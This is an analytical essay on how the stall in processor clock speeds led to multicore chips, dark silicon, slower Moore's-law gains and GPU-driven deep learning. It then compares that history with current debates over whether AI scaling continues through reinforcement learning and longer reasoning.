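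After the stall, computer performance grew by 23 per cent a year from 2003 to 2011, a return to roughly its pace before 1986. Growth slowed further after 2011, when the easy gains from the first few cores had run out. According to the textbook, this was partly because of Amdahl's law and, after 2015, slower growth in transistor counts.

None of the figures after 2007 measures single-thread performance alone. Since then, the fastest SPEC results have come from machines with automatic parallelization turned on, where the compiler finds parts of a program it can safely spread over several cores. Some of the measured growth therefore comes from extra cores, and a single core improved by less than the figures suggest.

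The size of the slowdown in single-threaded performance growth is uncertain. *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* (2012) cites a presentation by Bill Dally of Nvidia, who had predicted growth of 19 per cent a year and said that it had turned out closer to 5. Nvidia sells highly parallel graphics chips, so Dally had a commercial reason to emphasise how little ordinary processors were improving. Over eight years, growth of 5 per cent a year adds up to a 1.5-fold improvement, while 23 per cent a year adds up to a fivefold one. Both rates are less than half the earlier rate.

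Sutter's forecast holds up reasonably well against this record. He wrote that single-threaded programs were "likely not to get much faster" for the time being, except from larger caches. That was accurate if Dally was right. If the SPEC figures are closer to the truth, Sutter underestimated how much more performance designers could get out of each cycle, though he was right that the old pace was over. In 2011 the National Research Council reached the same judgement about the whole industry, and added that memory was falling further behind processors, which limits how much a faster core can help.

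The loss also affected programmers who had no interest in chip design. According to the 2026 textbook chapter, decades of faster processors had let them trade performance for productivity by moving from languages such as C to Java and Python, which are easier to write but slower to run. When single-thread growth slowed, hardware gains could make up for less of the speed lost in further trades of this kind.

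### Which firms gained

Slower growth in processor speed matters to the economy only if firms were making use of the faster chips. Neil Thompson, who studies the economics of computing at MIT, used the switch to multicore chips to test whether they were. Firms that buy better computers are often better managed too, so a simple comparison can't show whether the computers made them productive. The switch helped with this problem because firms had not chosen it and it benefited some of them more than others.

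Every firm that replaced its computers after 2005 got more cores but hardly any more clock speed. Firms whose main programs could spread their work over several cores kept benefiting from each new generation of chips, while other firms could use little of the improvement. Thompson therefore compared the productivity of Swedish firms before and after 2005, using the parallelism of their software to measure how exposed each firm was to the change.

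After the switch to multicore chips, productivity grew faster at firms with more parallel software. *The Economic Impact of Moore's Law* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2023) presents these results and concludes that firms whose software was ill-suited to multicore chips were "much less advantaged" by later improvements. It uses "Moore's law" in the popular sense, about speed, and dates the law's faltering to the switch.

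The study's argument depends on the switch to multicore having surprised customers, because firms that saw it coming could have bought suitable software in advance. Engineers at Intel and elsewhere did see it coming, but most customers probably did not. A Swedish manufacturer choosing an accounting system in 2001 is unlikely to have known about the engineers' warnings, and as late as 2002 Intel was publicly discussing 10 GHz chips.

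A second difficulty, harder to dismiss, is that firms don't choose their software at random, and those that run databases or engineering simulations differ from those that run mostly office programs. Comparing each firm with its own past removes differences that were there all along, but not the effects of other changes around 2005 that favoured the same firms, such as cheaper networks.

The study also can't measure how much the economy as a whole lost, because it compares firms only with one another. The gap it found could have opened because the well-suited firms did unusually well or because the others stagnated. The study covers only the first few years after the switch, when most software companies had barely begun to adapt. The gap may have closed later as they rewrote their programs, or widened as the number of cores grew. Still, the study is good evidence for the narrower claim that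 when hardware improves in a new way, the benefit depends on what software the user already runs, and that the difference is large enough to show in the accounts of ordinary firms.

### Dark silicon

Multicore chips soon hit the same heat limit as the single-core chips they had replaced. With voltage and clock speed fixed, power density still rises 1.4-fold each generation. If a chip's size and total power stay constant, only about 71 per cent of it can run at full speed after one generation, and about half after two. Engineers use the term "dark silicon" for the part that has to stay off.

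Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues (2011), in *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling*, estimated how far this would hold back performance. If performance doubled with each of five chip generations, processors would be 32 times as fast in 2024 as in 2008. The researchers combined three models to estimate how much of that gain multicore chips could deliver.

The first model describes the transistors. In its optimistic version, based on the industry's roadmap, clock speeds rise 3.9-fold by the end of the period. In its conservative version, based on predictions by Intel's Shekhar Borkar, they rise by 34 per cent. The second model describes single cores. The researchers collected performance and power figures for 152 real processors and used the best of the recent ones to work out how much speed a designer can get from a given amount of power and chip area.

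The third model combines the cores into a chip with a budget of 125 watts and 111 square millimetres, which is what the four cores of a high-end Intel chip used in 2008. It adds cores until the power or the area runs out, or until another core no longer helps. The researchers repeated this for 12 programs from PARSEC, a set of highly parallel benchmarks in which 75 to 99.99 per cent of the work can be split among cores. They tried several mixtures of large and small cores, and designs resembling graphics chips, and kept the fastest design for each program.

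The forecast average speed-up after five generations was 7.9 under the optimistic assumptions and 3.7 under the conservative ones. The "nearly 24-fold gap" reported in the abstract is the difference between the target of 32 and the optimistic forecast of 7.9. As a ratio, the target was about four times that forecast. The unused share of the area set aside for cores was 21 per cent after two generations and more than 50 per cent after five.

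Lack of power explains only part of this. When Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues kept the power budget at 125 watts and raised the parallel share of every program to as much as 99 per cent, most speed-ups still levelled off at about 15-fold. When they left the programs unchanged and raised the budget to 500 watts, eight of the 12 still gained no more than tenfold. Those eight were limited more by the parts of the program that could not run in parallel, as Amdahl's law describes, than by power. The model counts any chip area without a useful core as dark, so some of its dark silicon would have had power but no work to run.

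The researchers chose their assumptions to favour high performance. In the model, threads never wait for each other and cores never compete for access to memory. They therefore presented the results as upper bounds. Comparisons with real machines supported this, because the model usually predicted higher speeds than the machines reached.

### How the forecast has fared

A direct test would run the same 12 programs on a recent chip with the same area and power. The indirect evidence is mixed.

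The optimistic version was wrong about clock speeds. It implied that an Intel laptop processor of 2009, running at 3.06 GHz, would reach 11.8 GHz by the last generation, while the conservative version implied about 4.1 GHz. An eight-core Intel server chip near the end of the textbook's chart runs at 3.2 GHz, with a maximum of 5.1 GHz, far closer to the conservative version. The most quoted figure, 7.9, comes from the optimistic version, even though Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues themselves called the roadmap behind it much too optimistic.

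The conservative forecast amounted to performance growth of about 14 per cent a year on the parallel PARSEC programs. Performance on the SPEC programs grew by roughly 12 per cent a year to 2015 and 9 per cent a year since. The rates are similar, but the SPEC programs are much less parallel than the PARSEC ones, so the match only weakly supports the forecast.

Manufacturers of ordinary processors preferred to slow cores down rather than leave large areas of them permanently switched off. This is why the eight-core chip has two clock speeds. One core can run at up to 5.1 GHz while the others are mostly idle, but the chip's power rating guarantees only 3.2 GHz when all eight are working. With every core busy, each may therefore run more than a third below its top speed. Single-threaded programs lose less speed under this arrangement, because a lone thread can use much of the power budget.

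The economic part of the forecast failed. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues warned that within three to five years additional transistors might no longer be worth their cost, which could end Moore's law before manufacturers reached any physical limit. They thought the multicore era might last only nine years, until 2014. Chipmakers kept shrinking transistors well past that date, though perhaps more slowly. According to the *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis* chapter, Apple's M2 had about a fifth of the transistors in 2022 that doubling every two years would have produced. But the M2 is a laptop and tablet chip, and the largest chips of the time had several times as many transistors.

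In their warning, the researchers assumed that manufacturers would keep using new transistors for general-purpose cores. Manufacturers instead put many of them into graphics processors and other specialised circuits, which do a narrow class of work with much less energy. This shift was consistent with the researchers' call for radical changes in chip design, though they had doubted that the industry could find a solution in time.

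### The gains for work that divides easily

People who consider the multicore era a success can point out that averages over ordinary programs leave out the users who needed computing power most. Hennessy (2019), in *The End of Moore's Law & Faster General Purpose Computing*, credits the move from one core to 32 with a roughly 32-fold gain in throughput. No other single design change on his list contributed more to the million-fold improvement over 40 years.

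The figure of 32 is a count of cores, and it equals the speed-up only for work that divides perfectly. By Amdahl's law, a program that is 99 per cent parallel runs about 24 times faster on 32 cores, and one that is 95 per cent parallel about 12.5 times faster. But Hennessy is writing about throughput, the amount of work a machine finishes in a given time, rather than the time one task takes, and throughput is what matters to many organisations.

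A web server is the clearest case. It answers independent requests from thousands of people, so each core can handle a different request and rarely has to wait for the others. The owner benefits even if no page loads faster, because 32 cores can serve nearly 32 times as many visitors as one core, as long as memory and the network keep up. Even Sutter gave an example, a database server he had designed that ran each connection to another server on its own thread and handled more connections as the machine gained processors. He made the general point with the old joke that nine women can't produce a baby in one month. They can produce nine babies in nine months, so whether the work is parallel depends on whether the goal is to get one result sooner or more results in the same time.

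Graphics work divides just as well, because a computer can work out the colour of one part of an image without waiting for most of the others. When Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues applied their method to ray tracing, a technique that follows the paths of light through a scene, the best design for the last generation had 4,864 cores and left only 8 per cent of the area dark. The 12 PARSEC programs generally did much worse, even though they were already a favourable sample, but one reached a speed-up of 46.6 under the optimistic assumptions, well above the target of 32.

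Scientific computing also gained because researchers with a larger machine usually run a bigger problem rather than the old one faster. John Gustafson, then at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, argued in 1988 that this changes the arithmetic of Amdahl's law. Suppose a weather simulation needs 5 minutes of sequential preparation and 95 minutes of parallel calculation on one core. Sixteen cores finish it in about 11 minutes, which is the speed-up of 9.1 from the table. If the researchers instead use the 16 cores to simulate 16 times as many points in the atmosphere, the run takes 100 minutes, while one core would have needed 1,525. The speed-up rises to about 15 because the sequential part still takes 5 minutes but is a much smaller share of the total work.

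This works only if the sequential part doesn't grow with the problem and the bigger problem is worth solving. A finer weather forecast is usually worth computing, but word processing has no bigger problem to solve.

Some of the benefit also reached people whose own programs didn't run in parallel. As phones replaced desktop computers for many purposes, the heavy work moved to data centres, which the 2026 textbook chapter describes as warehouses of 50,000 servers designed to act as one computer. A phone that translates a street sign sends the picture to a data centre and receives the translation. Its user benefits from tens of thousands of cores without owning them, because millions of people request translations at once and their independent requests can be processed in parallel. People who still relied on single-threaded programs on their own machines got only the slower growth shown in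 the SPEC record, or less.

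## How parallel chips carried Moore's law on and made deep learning practical

Smaller transistors used to mean more transistors per chip, a lower cost for each one, less energy per operation, and a faster clock. Clock speed stopped improving around 2005, while the other gains continued but slowed at different times. Transistors on the newest chips may now be getting more expensive.

### What continued and what slowed

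Chipmakers still put more transistors on each chip, though the growth has slowed. In *What's next for computing?*, Koomey (2026) previewed a database of processors from 1975 to 2025 and concluded that Moore's law is "definitely slowing", but the chart covers only ordinary processors. The number of transistors per chip also depends on what one calls a chip. According to Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Semiconductors* (2026), manufacturers now join several pieces of silicon into one "superchip", so a product can gain transistors without any of them getting smaller.

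Transistor density grew by about 50 per cent a year from 1998 to 2010 and much more slowly afterwards, according to *Yarı iletkenlerde yeni yol haritası*, a Turkish report by DonanımHaber on the roadmap of the Belgian chip research centre imec. Each new generation still packs circuits much more tightly. *Defying Moore*, an article in Communications of the ACM, estimates that a circuit takes up 14 per cent as much area on the 3-nanometre process as on the 12-nanometre one, three generations earlier. (These names no longer correspond to any length on the chip.) That is a sevenfold gain in density, close to the eightfold gain that halving the area each generation would give. But new generations now arrive less often. Intel introduced one every two years until 2014, and *Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm, 2018) found that the next gap was approaching four years.

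Memory has improved less than logic. The cells of SRAM, the fast memory used for caches, have barely shrunk since the 7-nanometre generation, according to *Towards Memory Specialization* (2025). Of the older ways to make chips faster, Sutter expected only larger caches to keep helping existing programs. *The Future of Memory* (2025) reports that the cost per byte of DRAM, a computer's main memory, has been flat for more than a decade.

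Energy per operation has fallen more slowly than density has risen. In the estimates in *Defying Moore*, a circuit on the 3-nanometre process uses 43 per cent of the power it needed at 12 nanometres. Seven such circuits fit in the old area and together give off about three times the heat, which is the problem behind dark silicon. TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, began mass production of its 2-nanometre chips in late 2025. According to Money.bg's *Половин век чиповете се подчиняваха на Закона на Мур за чиповете*, a Bulgarian business report, these chips offer either 10 to 15 per cent more speed or 25 to 30 per cent less power. Under Dennard's rules, they would have offered both 40 per cent more speed and half the power per transistor.

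### Cheaper transistors and cheaper processors

The cost of a transistor is the cost of processing a unit of silicon area multiplied by the area the transistor takes up. For decades the processing cost per unit area rose only slowly, because manufacturers kept moving to larger wafers, the discs of silicon from which they cut chips. The area of each transistor roughly halved with each generation. Flamm calculates that transistors should therefore have become 21 per cent cheaper a year when generations came every three years, and almost 30 per cent cheaper a year when they came every two.

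To see how much of this reached buyers, Flamm collected two decades of Intel's list prices for desktop processors. Newer processors were better, so he estimated how much each characteristic, such as clock speed or cache size, added to the price, then tracked how the price changed for processors of the same quality.

| Period | Change in quality-adjusted price per year |
|---|---|
| Sept 1998 – Oct 2001 | −73% |
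| Oct 2001 – Feb 2004 | −50% |
| Feb 2004 – Jan 2006 | −14% |
| Jan 2006 – Jan 2009 | −37% |
| Jan 2009 – Nov 2010 | −14% |
| Nov 2010 – July 2014 | −3% |

At the first rate, the equivalent of a $300 processor cost about $81 a year later. At the last rate it cost $291.

The table shows clear changes after 2004 and again around 2010, but prices are an imperfect guide to technology. Intel dominated the market, so it may have kept the savings from cheaper transistors for itself. Retail prices, which Flamm used as a check, show a similar pattern but end in 2010, before the slowest period. Intel's own cost figures conflict. In 2012 the company told investors that its cost per transistor had fallen by about 30 per cent a year in the early 2000s and by 18 per cent a year more recently. In 2015 it put the earlier declines at only 12 to 18 per cent and showed them speeding up. Flamm suspects that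 Intel had switched from using the area of real chips to using a theoretical area per transistor.

Evidence from other manufacturers also suggests that transistor costs stopped falling as fast as they used to. Chip designers who paid contract manufacturers complained after 2012 that new generations no longer made transistors cheaper, and the Stanford Emerging Technology Review dates the levelling-off to about the same year. *Defying Moore* gives more favourable estimates, with the cost of a transistor falling by 38 per cent between the 12- and 7-nanometre generations and by another fifth by 3 nanometres. Even by these estimates, the cost fell by only half over three generations, whereas under the old pattern it would have fallen by seven-eighths.

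The cost per transistor may be rising on the newest processes. In *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, Bajarin (2026) estimates that a billion transistors on a large AI chip cost about $5.40 at TSMC's 5-nanometre generation and will cost roughly $11 at A16, the generation after 2 nanometres. Bajarin's firm sells its analysis to investors and keeps the full model private, and Bajarin trusts the direction more than the amounts. The estimate also concerns very large chips, which manufacturers discard more often because of defects, so the trend may be more favourable for smaller chips.

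### Whether Moore's law still holds

People who disagree about whether Moore's law is dead are often talking about different quantities. Hutcheson, a champion of the law for over 40 years, calls it dead in *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law* (2025) because the cost of processing a wafer is rising faster than density. To Hutcheson, the law was always about lower prices creating new demand. *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* (Shilov, 2026) reports that imec expects miniaturization to continue for more than a decade, but under a revised version of the law that gives more weight to the size of standard cells, the small blocks designers use to build circuits.

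Both sides have commercial interests. Nvidia, which uses the phrase "post-Moore's law era" on its blog (Merritt, in *Heeding Huang's Law*), markets its chips on their design. Imec develops manufacturing technology for chipmakers.

Transistor counts in ordinary processors now take longer to double than the two years Moore's law predicts. Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, said in late 2023 that the doubling time was closer to three years. That still gives a tenfold increase per decade, compared with 32-fold at the old rate. The law's claim about cost probably stopped holding more than ten years ago.

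None of this is a change of paradigm in Dosi's sense. Flamm describes Moore's law as the history of a single manufacturing platform, and manufacturers still use that platform to print silicon transistors with light, although they have changed the transistors' shape and some of their materials. In 2016 Bill Holt, who ran manufacturing at Intel, expected the company to need a new kind of switch within four or five years, but TSMC's 2-nanometre chips still use silicon transistors.

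Chipmakers changed how they improved performance. In mid-2004 Intel began distinguishing its processors mainly by model number instead of clock speed. *CMOS 2.0* (2025) traces how chipmakers turned higher density into performance, first through Dennard scaling, then through multicore designs, and more recently through specialised cores and accelerators (chips or circuits for a narrow class of work).

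Programmers now had to do part of the work of making computers faster, which Flamm points out was expensive. Studies of packaged software found that quality-adjusted prices fell by 6 to 20 per cent a year, far more slowly than processor prices had fallen, so the work had passed to an industry that was slower at cutting costs.

### Why matrix arithmetic suited the new chips

Graphics processing units, or GPUs, were the first widely sold chips to take parallelism much further than a few cores. Manufacturers designed them for video games, whose graphics divide easily into independent parts. The arithmetic in neural networks does too. Each layer of a network multiplies its inputs $x_j$ by adjustable weights $W_{ij}$ and adds up the results:

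$$y_i = \sum_j W_{ij}\,x_j.$$

No output $y_i$ depends on another output of the same layer, so a chip can compute them all at once. Developers usually process many examples together, which turns the calculation into a multiplication of two matrices. If each matrix has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, their product has a million entries, and each entry takes 1,000 multiplications. The layers must run in order, but each contains so much parallel work that Amdahl's law allows a very large speed-up.

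Matrix arithmetic also needs little control logic. An ordinary processor spends most of its energy on fetching instructions, decoding them and predicting which will come next. Dally (2023), in *Hardware for Deep Learning*, describes a processor that uses 250 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) to carry out one instruction, although adding two 16-bit numbers takes only 0.03. The operations in a matrix multiplication are known long in advance, so one instruction can start many of them. By Dally's figures, overhead takes about 95 per cent of the energy when a GPU instruction performs a simple multiply-and-add, but only about 21 per cent when it multiplies small blocks of a matrix.

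The chip can also use each number many times. Reading a 32-bit number from main memory takes 640 picojoules, while multiplying two such numbers takes about 4. In the example above, the chip uses each number in 1,000 multiplications. If it can store the number between uses, reading that number adds only 0.64 picojoules per multiplication.

Finally, programmers who trained neural networks had less to rewrite than the programmers Sutter was addressing. *Defying Moore* reports that four operations account for 81 per cent of the time that a GPU spends training ResNet-50, a common image-recognition network. A few specialists can write fast parallel versions of such operations for everyone who trains networks. This restored some of the free lunch, because programs could again get faster without their authors rewriting them. According to Dally, better software alone made Nvidia's A100, a data-centre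 GPU, up to 2.5 times as fast on standard training tests within two and a half years.

### AlexNet

The demonstration that convinced most researchers came in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network in an annual contest for programs identifying what was in photographs. The network, later called AlexNet, had about 60 million parameters and was trained on 1.2 million labelled images. Its five best guesses did not include the right answer for 15.3 per cent of the test images, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up.

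Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained AlexNet on two Nvidia GTX 580 gaming graphics cards. Each card had only 3 gigabytes of memory, too little for the whole network, so they put half of it on each card, and the halves exchanged data only at certain layers. Training took five to six days.

Ordinary processors could do such work, but it took many of them. In the same year, researchers at Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned, among other things, to recognise cats. The Next Platform, a site about high-performance computing, reports that Nvidia repeated the job faster on 48 GPUs, using software that grew into cuDNN, Nvidia's library of neural-network operations.

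### Nvidia's thousandfold gain

Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, said in 2023 that the performance of a single GPU at running trained networks had risen 1,000-fold in ten years. His chart runs from the K20X of 2012, at 3.94 trillion operations per second, to the H100, at 4,000 trillion. He attributed the gain to four factors, which *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) updated for the newer B200.

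| Source of gain | To the H100 | To the B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16 | 32 |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 | 3 |
| Sparsity | 2 | 2 |
| Larger chip | – | 2 |
| Product | 1,000 | 4,800 |

The products match the claimed totals of 1,000 and 5,000. The largest factor comes from less precise numbers. The K20X worked with 32-bit numbers, while the H100 can work with 8-bit ones, which are usually accurate enough for a trained network. Multiplying 8-bit whole numbers takes roughly 16 times less energy than multiplying 32-bit ones (0.2 versus 3.1 picojoules), according to figures that Dally takes from Mark Horowitz. Complex instructions multiply blocks of a matrix. Sparsity means that the developer sets half of the weights to zero in a fixed pattern and the chip skips the multiplications by zero.

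By this account, smaller transistors contributed a factor of only 2.5, and the other three sources of improvement would have given a 400-fold gain without them. That probably understates the effect of shrinking, because smaller transistors also made room for the new arithmetic circuits. But *Defying Moore*, which doesn't come from Nvidia, also finds a small effect, estimating that moving a chip of fixed size from 12 to 3 nanometres speeds up typical deep learning by at most 2.9 times.

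The reasoning is a version of Amdahl's law. Suppose that 64 per cent of the running time goes on arithmetic, 26 per cent on moving data to and from memory, and 10 per cent on small operations that mostly wait. Smaller transistors speed up the arithmetic 14.5-fold and the small operations about 2.6-fold, but leave the memory no faster:

$$\frac{1}{0.64/14.5 + 0.10/2.6 + 0.26/1} \approx 2.9.$$

The article argues for specialised chips on older processes, and a low figure supports that argument. However, the model tended to slightly overestimate how much faster one Nvidia GPU would be than its predecessor.

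Dally's total deserves more scepticism than his breakdown, because it compares peak rates, which real programs seldom reach, and 32-bit operations with 8-bit ones. Without sparsity, the H100's rate is 2,000 trillion operations a second, a 500-fold gain. With the 16-bit numbers common in training, it is about 1,000 trillion, or 250-fold. Part of the later gain also came from using more electricity. From the K20X to the B200, performance rose 5,000-fold and efficiency 1,250-fold, so the B200 uses about four times the power. Still, 250-fold is far more than ordinary programs gained. Performance on the SPEC programs rose about 2.6-fold between 2012 and 2022, based on growth of 12 per cent a year to 2015 and the revised 9 per cent a year after that. The older estimate of 3.5 per cent a year after 2015 would make the gain about 1.8-fold.

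### The hardware lottery

The main ideas behind AlexNet were more than twenty years old. In the 1980s, researchers had trained networks by backpropagation, the method that works out how to adjust each weight, and by 1989 they had used networks of a similar design to read handwritten digits. Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, explained the delay in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) by arguing that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Processors of the 1980s and 1990s were good at following branching rules, which favoured the rule-based approach to AI, but poor at the large matrix multiplications that neural networks need. Neural networks became practical when researchers started using graphics chips, whose development the games industry had funded.

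Hooker also warned that specialised chips make it harder for research ideas that don't suit them to succeed. Her example was capsule networks, an alternative design for image recognition whose operations run badly on hardware built for ordinary matrix multiplication. Nvidia's recent H100 chip raises the same concern because it has circuits for the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A rival design therefore has to be much better before it is worth running.

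Her argument is better at explaining when neural networks succeeded than why they beat the alternatives, because nobody can observe which ideas would have won on different hardware. AlexNet also depended on a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, which did not exist before 2009. With the same GPUs and only a few thousand images, the network would probably have memorised them and done badly on new ones.

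### How far AI depends on the turn

Today's AI is partly a product of the chip industry's turn to parallelism, although GPUs predate that turn. Nvidia was selling graphics chips in the 1990s, while clock speeds were still climbing. When clock speeds stalled, ordinary processors improved more slowly, which made GPUs more attractive. If ordinary processors had kept improving by 52 per cent a year from 2003 to 2011, instead of 23 per cent, they would have been about five times as fast in 2011 as they actually were, and the GPU's advantage would have been that much smaller. A researcher deciding whether to spend months rewriting a program for a graphics card would have had a good reason to wait for a faster processor instead.

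Chipmakers, in turn, have come to depend on demand from AI. Bajarin argues that without it, rising costs would have forced them to slow down much more, because few other customers can afford transistors that no longer get cheaper.

Deep learning is a large part of why the turn to parallel chips now looks like a success. Without it, the record after 2005 would mainly be slower performance growth for ordinary programs and good results in graphics, scientific computing and web servers. The chip industry's recovery and the rise of deep learning are therefore not two independent cases of progress continuing by new means.

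The turn to parallel chips also changed which applications benefited most from new hardware. Compilers and office programs had gained from every increase in clock speed but gained little from a chip with thousands of arithmetic units. Neural networks, which few companies used in 2005, gained more than almost anything else. Someone forecasting that year from the programs already in use would have predicted the slowdown but missed the largest benefit.

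## Two opposite lessons drawn from the clock-speed stall

Late in 2024, The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had run into problems with their next generation of models. Many commentators concluded that AI scaling was over. Writers on both sides of that question have used the clock-speed stall as evidence.

### The case that progress moves to a new axis

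Patel, Nishball and colleagues (2024) of SemiAnalysis accept in *Scaling Laws* that pretraining had become harder. Developers had already used the best text, such as textbooks and documentation, and a training run ten times larger would need more chips than fit in one data centre. But Patel and colleagues argue that developers could also spend compute on generating training data, on RL and on longer reasoning, so critics who looked only at pretraining were repeating the mistake of computer enthusiasts in 2004 who watched only clock speeds. They expect the scaling laws for these different uses of compute to "stack", so that overall scaling continues, as Moore's law has for over 50 years.

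Their example of stacking is Claude 3.5 Opus, a large model that Anthropic trained in 2024 and did not release. According to Patel and colleagues, the model improved as much as its size predicted but would have been expensive to run. Anthropic used it to write training examples and score answers for a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which became much better at almost the same running cost. Critics took the larger model's absence as a sign of failure, but if this account is right, more pretraining did help, and customers saw the benefit in a different product.

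Patel and colleagues also point to spending. Amazon was preparing 400,000 of its own AI chips for Anthropic, at an estimated cost of $6.5 billion, and would be unlikely to do so if scaling had stopped working. This is weak evidence because it shows only what the companies expected, and companies can be wrong, as Intel was when it kept developing its Tejas chip until a few months before cancelling it.

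Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a similar argument the same month in his newsletter, Import AI (2024), after OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3. He conceded that scaling had hit a wall "in a very narrow sense", because larger models were gaining less on hard tests than earlier ones had. But he expected faster progress in 2025 than in 2024 because, he wrote, RL and longer reasoning "will stack on other things in AI, like better pretrained models". His one caveat was cost, since the best-scoring version of o3 used 170 times as much compute as the low-scoring one.

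Clark also thought that almost nobody was prepared for how drastic the progress would be. In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), the AI safety organisation Redwood Research judges that RL and reasoning models probably pushed progress somewhat above its earlier trend in 2025, but not enough to count as a massive break. This supports the direction of Clark's forecast more than its size.

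In February 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a leading optimist, denied that anything had stalled. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he said that pretraining was still producing gains and that RL now scaled in the same way. On a wide variety of tasks, he said, performance rose with the logarithm of training time, which means that each tenfold increase in training time added about the same number of points.

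Amodei sees the gains from scaling pretraining and RL as cases of a hypothesis he wrote down in 2017. It holds that clever methods matter little compared with a few basic ingredients, chiefly compute, plenty of good and varied data, long training, and an objective that keeps working at larger scale, such as predicting text or earning rewards in RL. If he is right, AI has had no counterpart to the stall in clock speeds, because developers began scaling RL while scaling pretraining still worked. He and Clark speak for a company that has to persuade investors to pay for more compute.

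### How the optimists match chips with AI

The optimistic reading pairs three quantities in chips with three in AI.

| Chips | AI | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| Clock speed | Pretraining compute | Stalls or becomes much harder to raise |
| Number of cores | RL and inference compute | Takes over as the main source of gains |
| Number of transistors | Total compute | Keeps growing throughout |

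On this reading, deep learning survives as a paradigm in Dosi's sense, just as the silicon transistor did. A reasoning model is still a large neural network, and developers make it by training a pretrained model further. Clark described o3's gains as coming "on top of already existing powerful base models". Nothing in the reports of late 2024 suggested that anything was about to replace such networks.

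Adding inference compute is only partly like adding cores. Extra cores do work in parallel, and so do some AI systems. Grok 4 Heavy, for example, has several agents work on the same task at once, according to Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025). But a single model that reasons at length works in sequence, because each token it writes depends on the ones before, so extra processors don't let it write later steps of an argument before earlier ones.

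*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) argues that for many problems, further progress requires more sequential computation, and that parallel computation cannot substitute for it. It classifies RL as a serial method and imitation learning as a parallel one. Pretraining is a form of imitation learning, since the model learns to continue text as its human writers did. By this classification, pretraining resembles adding cores, while RL and long reasoning resemble raising the clock speed, the reverse of the optimists' table.

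The table therefore matches the axes by the order in which they became important, not by the kind of computation they involve, and this affects what we can predict from the precedent. Amdahl's law limits how much extra cores can speed up a program whose steps depend on one another. A similar limit applies to AI systems that divide a task among many agents, because some steps have to wait for others, but not to a single long chain of reasoning, which is limited by time, cost and the risk that an early mistake spoils everything after it.

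Transistor count is also an imperfect analogue for total compute. For decades, chips gained transistors without a matching rise in price, so buyers got more for the same money, but total compute can grow simply because companies spend more. *Slowdown After 2028* predicts that funding can't sustain the current growth beyond about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Without that success, repeating this decade's increase in pretraining compute would take until about 2050.

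*The Race to Efficiency* (2025) argues that an exponential trend lasts only if people keep improving a measure that covers costs as well as results. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, applies this to AI. The compute in a scaling law is an amount of calculation, regardless of the machine or the cost. Diminishing returns therefore make each further improvement more burdensome unless better hardware, algorithms and systems keep making the calculation cheaper.

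The exponent of a scaling law determines how much cheaper compute must become for a developer with a fixed budget to reduce a model's error. With an exponent of 0.05, halving the error takes a millionfold increase in compute, or 20 doublings, so efficiency would have to double 20 times. That would take 40 years at one doubling every two years, the pace of Moore's law, or ten years at one every six months. The amount of compute a developer can buy per dollar is therefore a better counterpart to transistor count than total compute is. Lu treats Moore's law as an expectation around which an industry organises its work, so the comparison supports optimism only if AI developers keep finding efficiency gains of this size.

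### A different mapping of the power wall

*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (Lin, Pao and colleagues, 2026) draws on the same episode but maps it onto AI differently. It compares the power wall to an "energy wall" in the use of language models. Generating a token takes more energy the more parameters a model has, so developers can't keep making models larger. The paper compares dark silicon to the parameters of a huge model, because using all of them for every token would be too slow and expensive. Many developers therefore build mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. The paper describes these models as descendants of the multicore chip.

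Lin and colleagues compare long reasoning with Turbo Boost, an Intel feature that temporarily raises a processor's clock speed for demanding work. They liken reasoning at the highest setting to overclocking, which gains a little performance for a lot of extra power. SemiAnalysis presents long reasoning as a way around the wall, whereas Lin and colleagues see too much of it as an inefficient attempt to push through. They expect developers to get around the wall by combining models of different sizes, as phone chips combine large and small cores. They say that Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code already does this, with a larger model planning the work and a smaller one carrying it out.

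Some of these comparisons are loose. Turbo Boost finishes the same work sooner, while a reasoning model takes longer because it does more work. The cores of a multicore chip can all run at once, but a mixture-of-experts model leaves most of its parameters idle for any one token. Lin and colleagues also exaggerate the energy wall when they write that running a 405-billion-parameter model takes as much power as a data centre. At 8 bits per parameter, such a model occupies 405 gigabytes and fits in one server with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs. Serving it takes a data centre when it has millions of users.

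The paper by Lin and colleagues is a conceptual survey and, as they make clear, contains no new experiments. But it shows how little the history of chips settles about AI. Lin and colleagues agree with SemiAnalysis about what happened to processors, yet one group compares long reasoning to adding cores and the other compares it to speeding up the clock.

### The case that trends end without warning

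Sceptics of AI scaling start from the clock-speed curve, which rose for decades and then went flat without first showing any sign of slowing. They also cite aircraft, whose speeds stopped rising in the 1970s. Jet airliners of the late 1950s already cruised at roughly four-fifths of the speed of sound, and today's are hardly faster. Drag rises steeply near the speed of sound, and airlines chose to save fuel. The United States banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land in 1973, but the ban can't be the whole explanation, because airliners also stay well below that speed over the oceans.

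On this reading, business decisions ended both trends. Manufacturers stopped improving a measure once further gains cost more than customers would pay. An AI developer could make the same decision about larger models, and nobody could predict it by extrapolating a trend. Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor similarly argue in their December 2024 essay *Is AI progress slowing down?* that the most important question for large models is whether scaling makes business sense, not whether it is technically possible.

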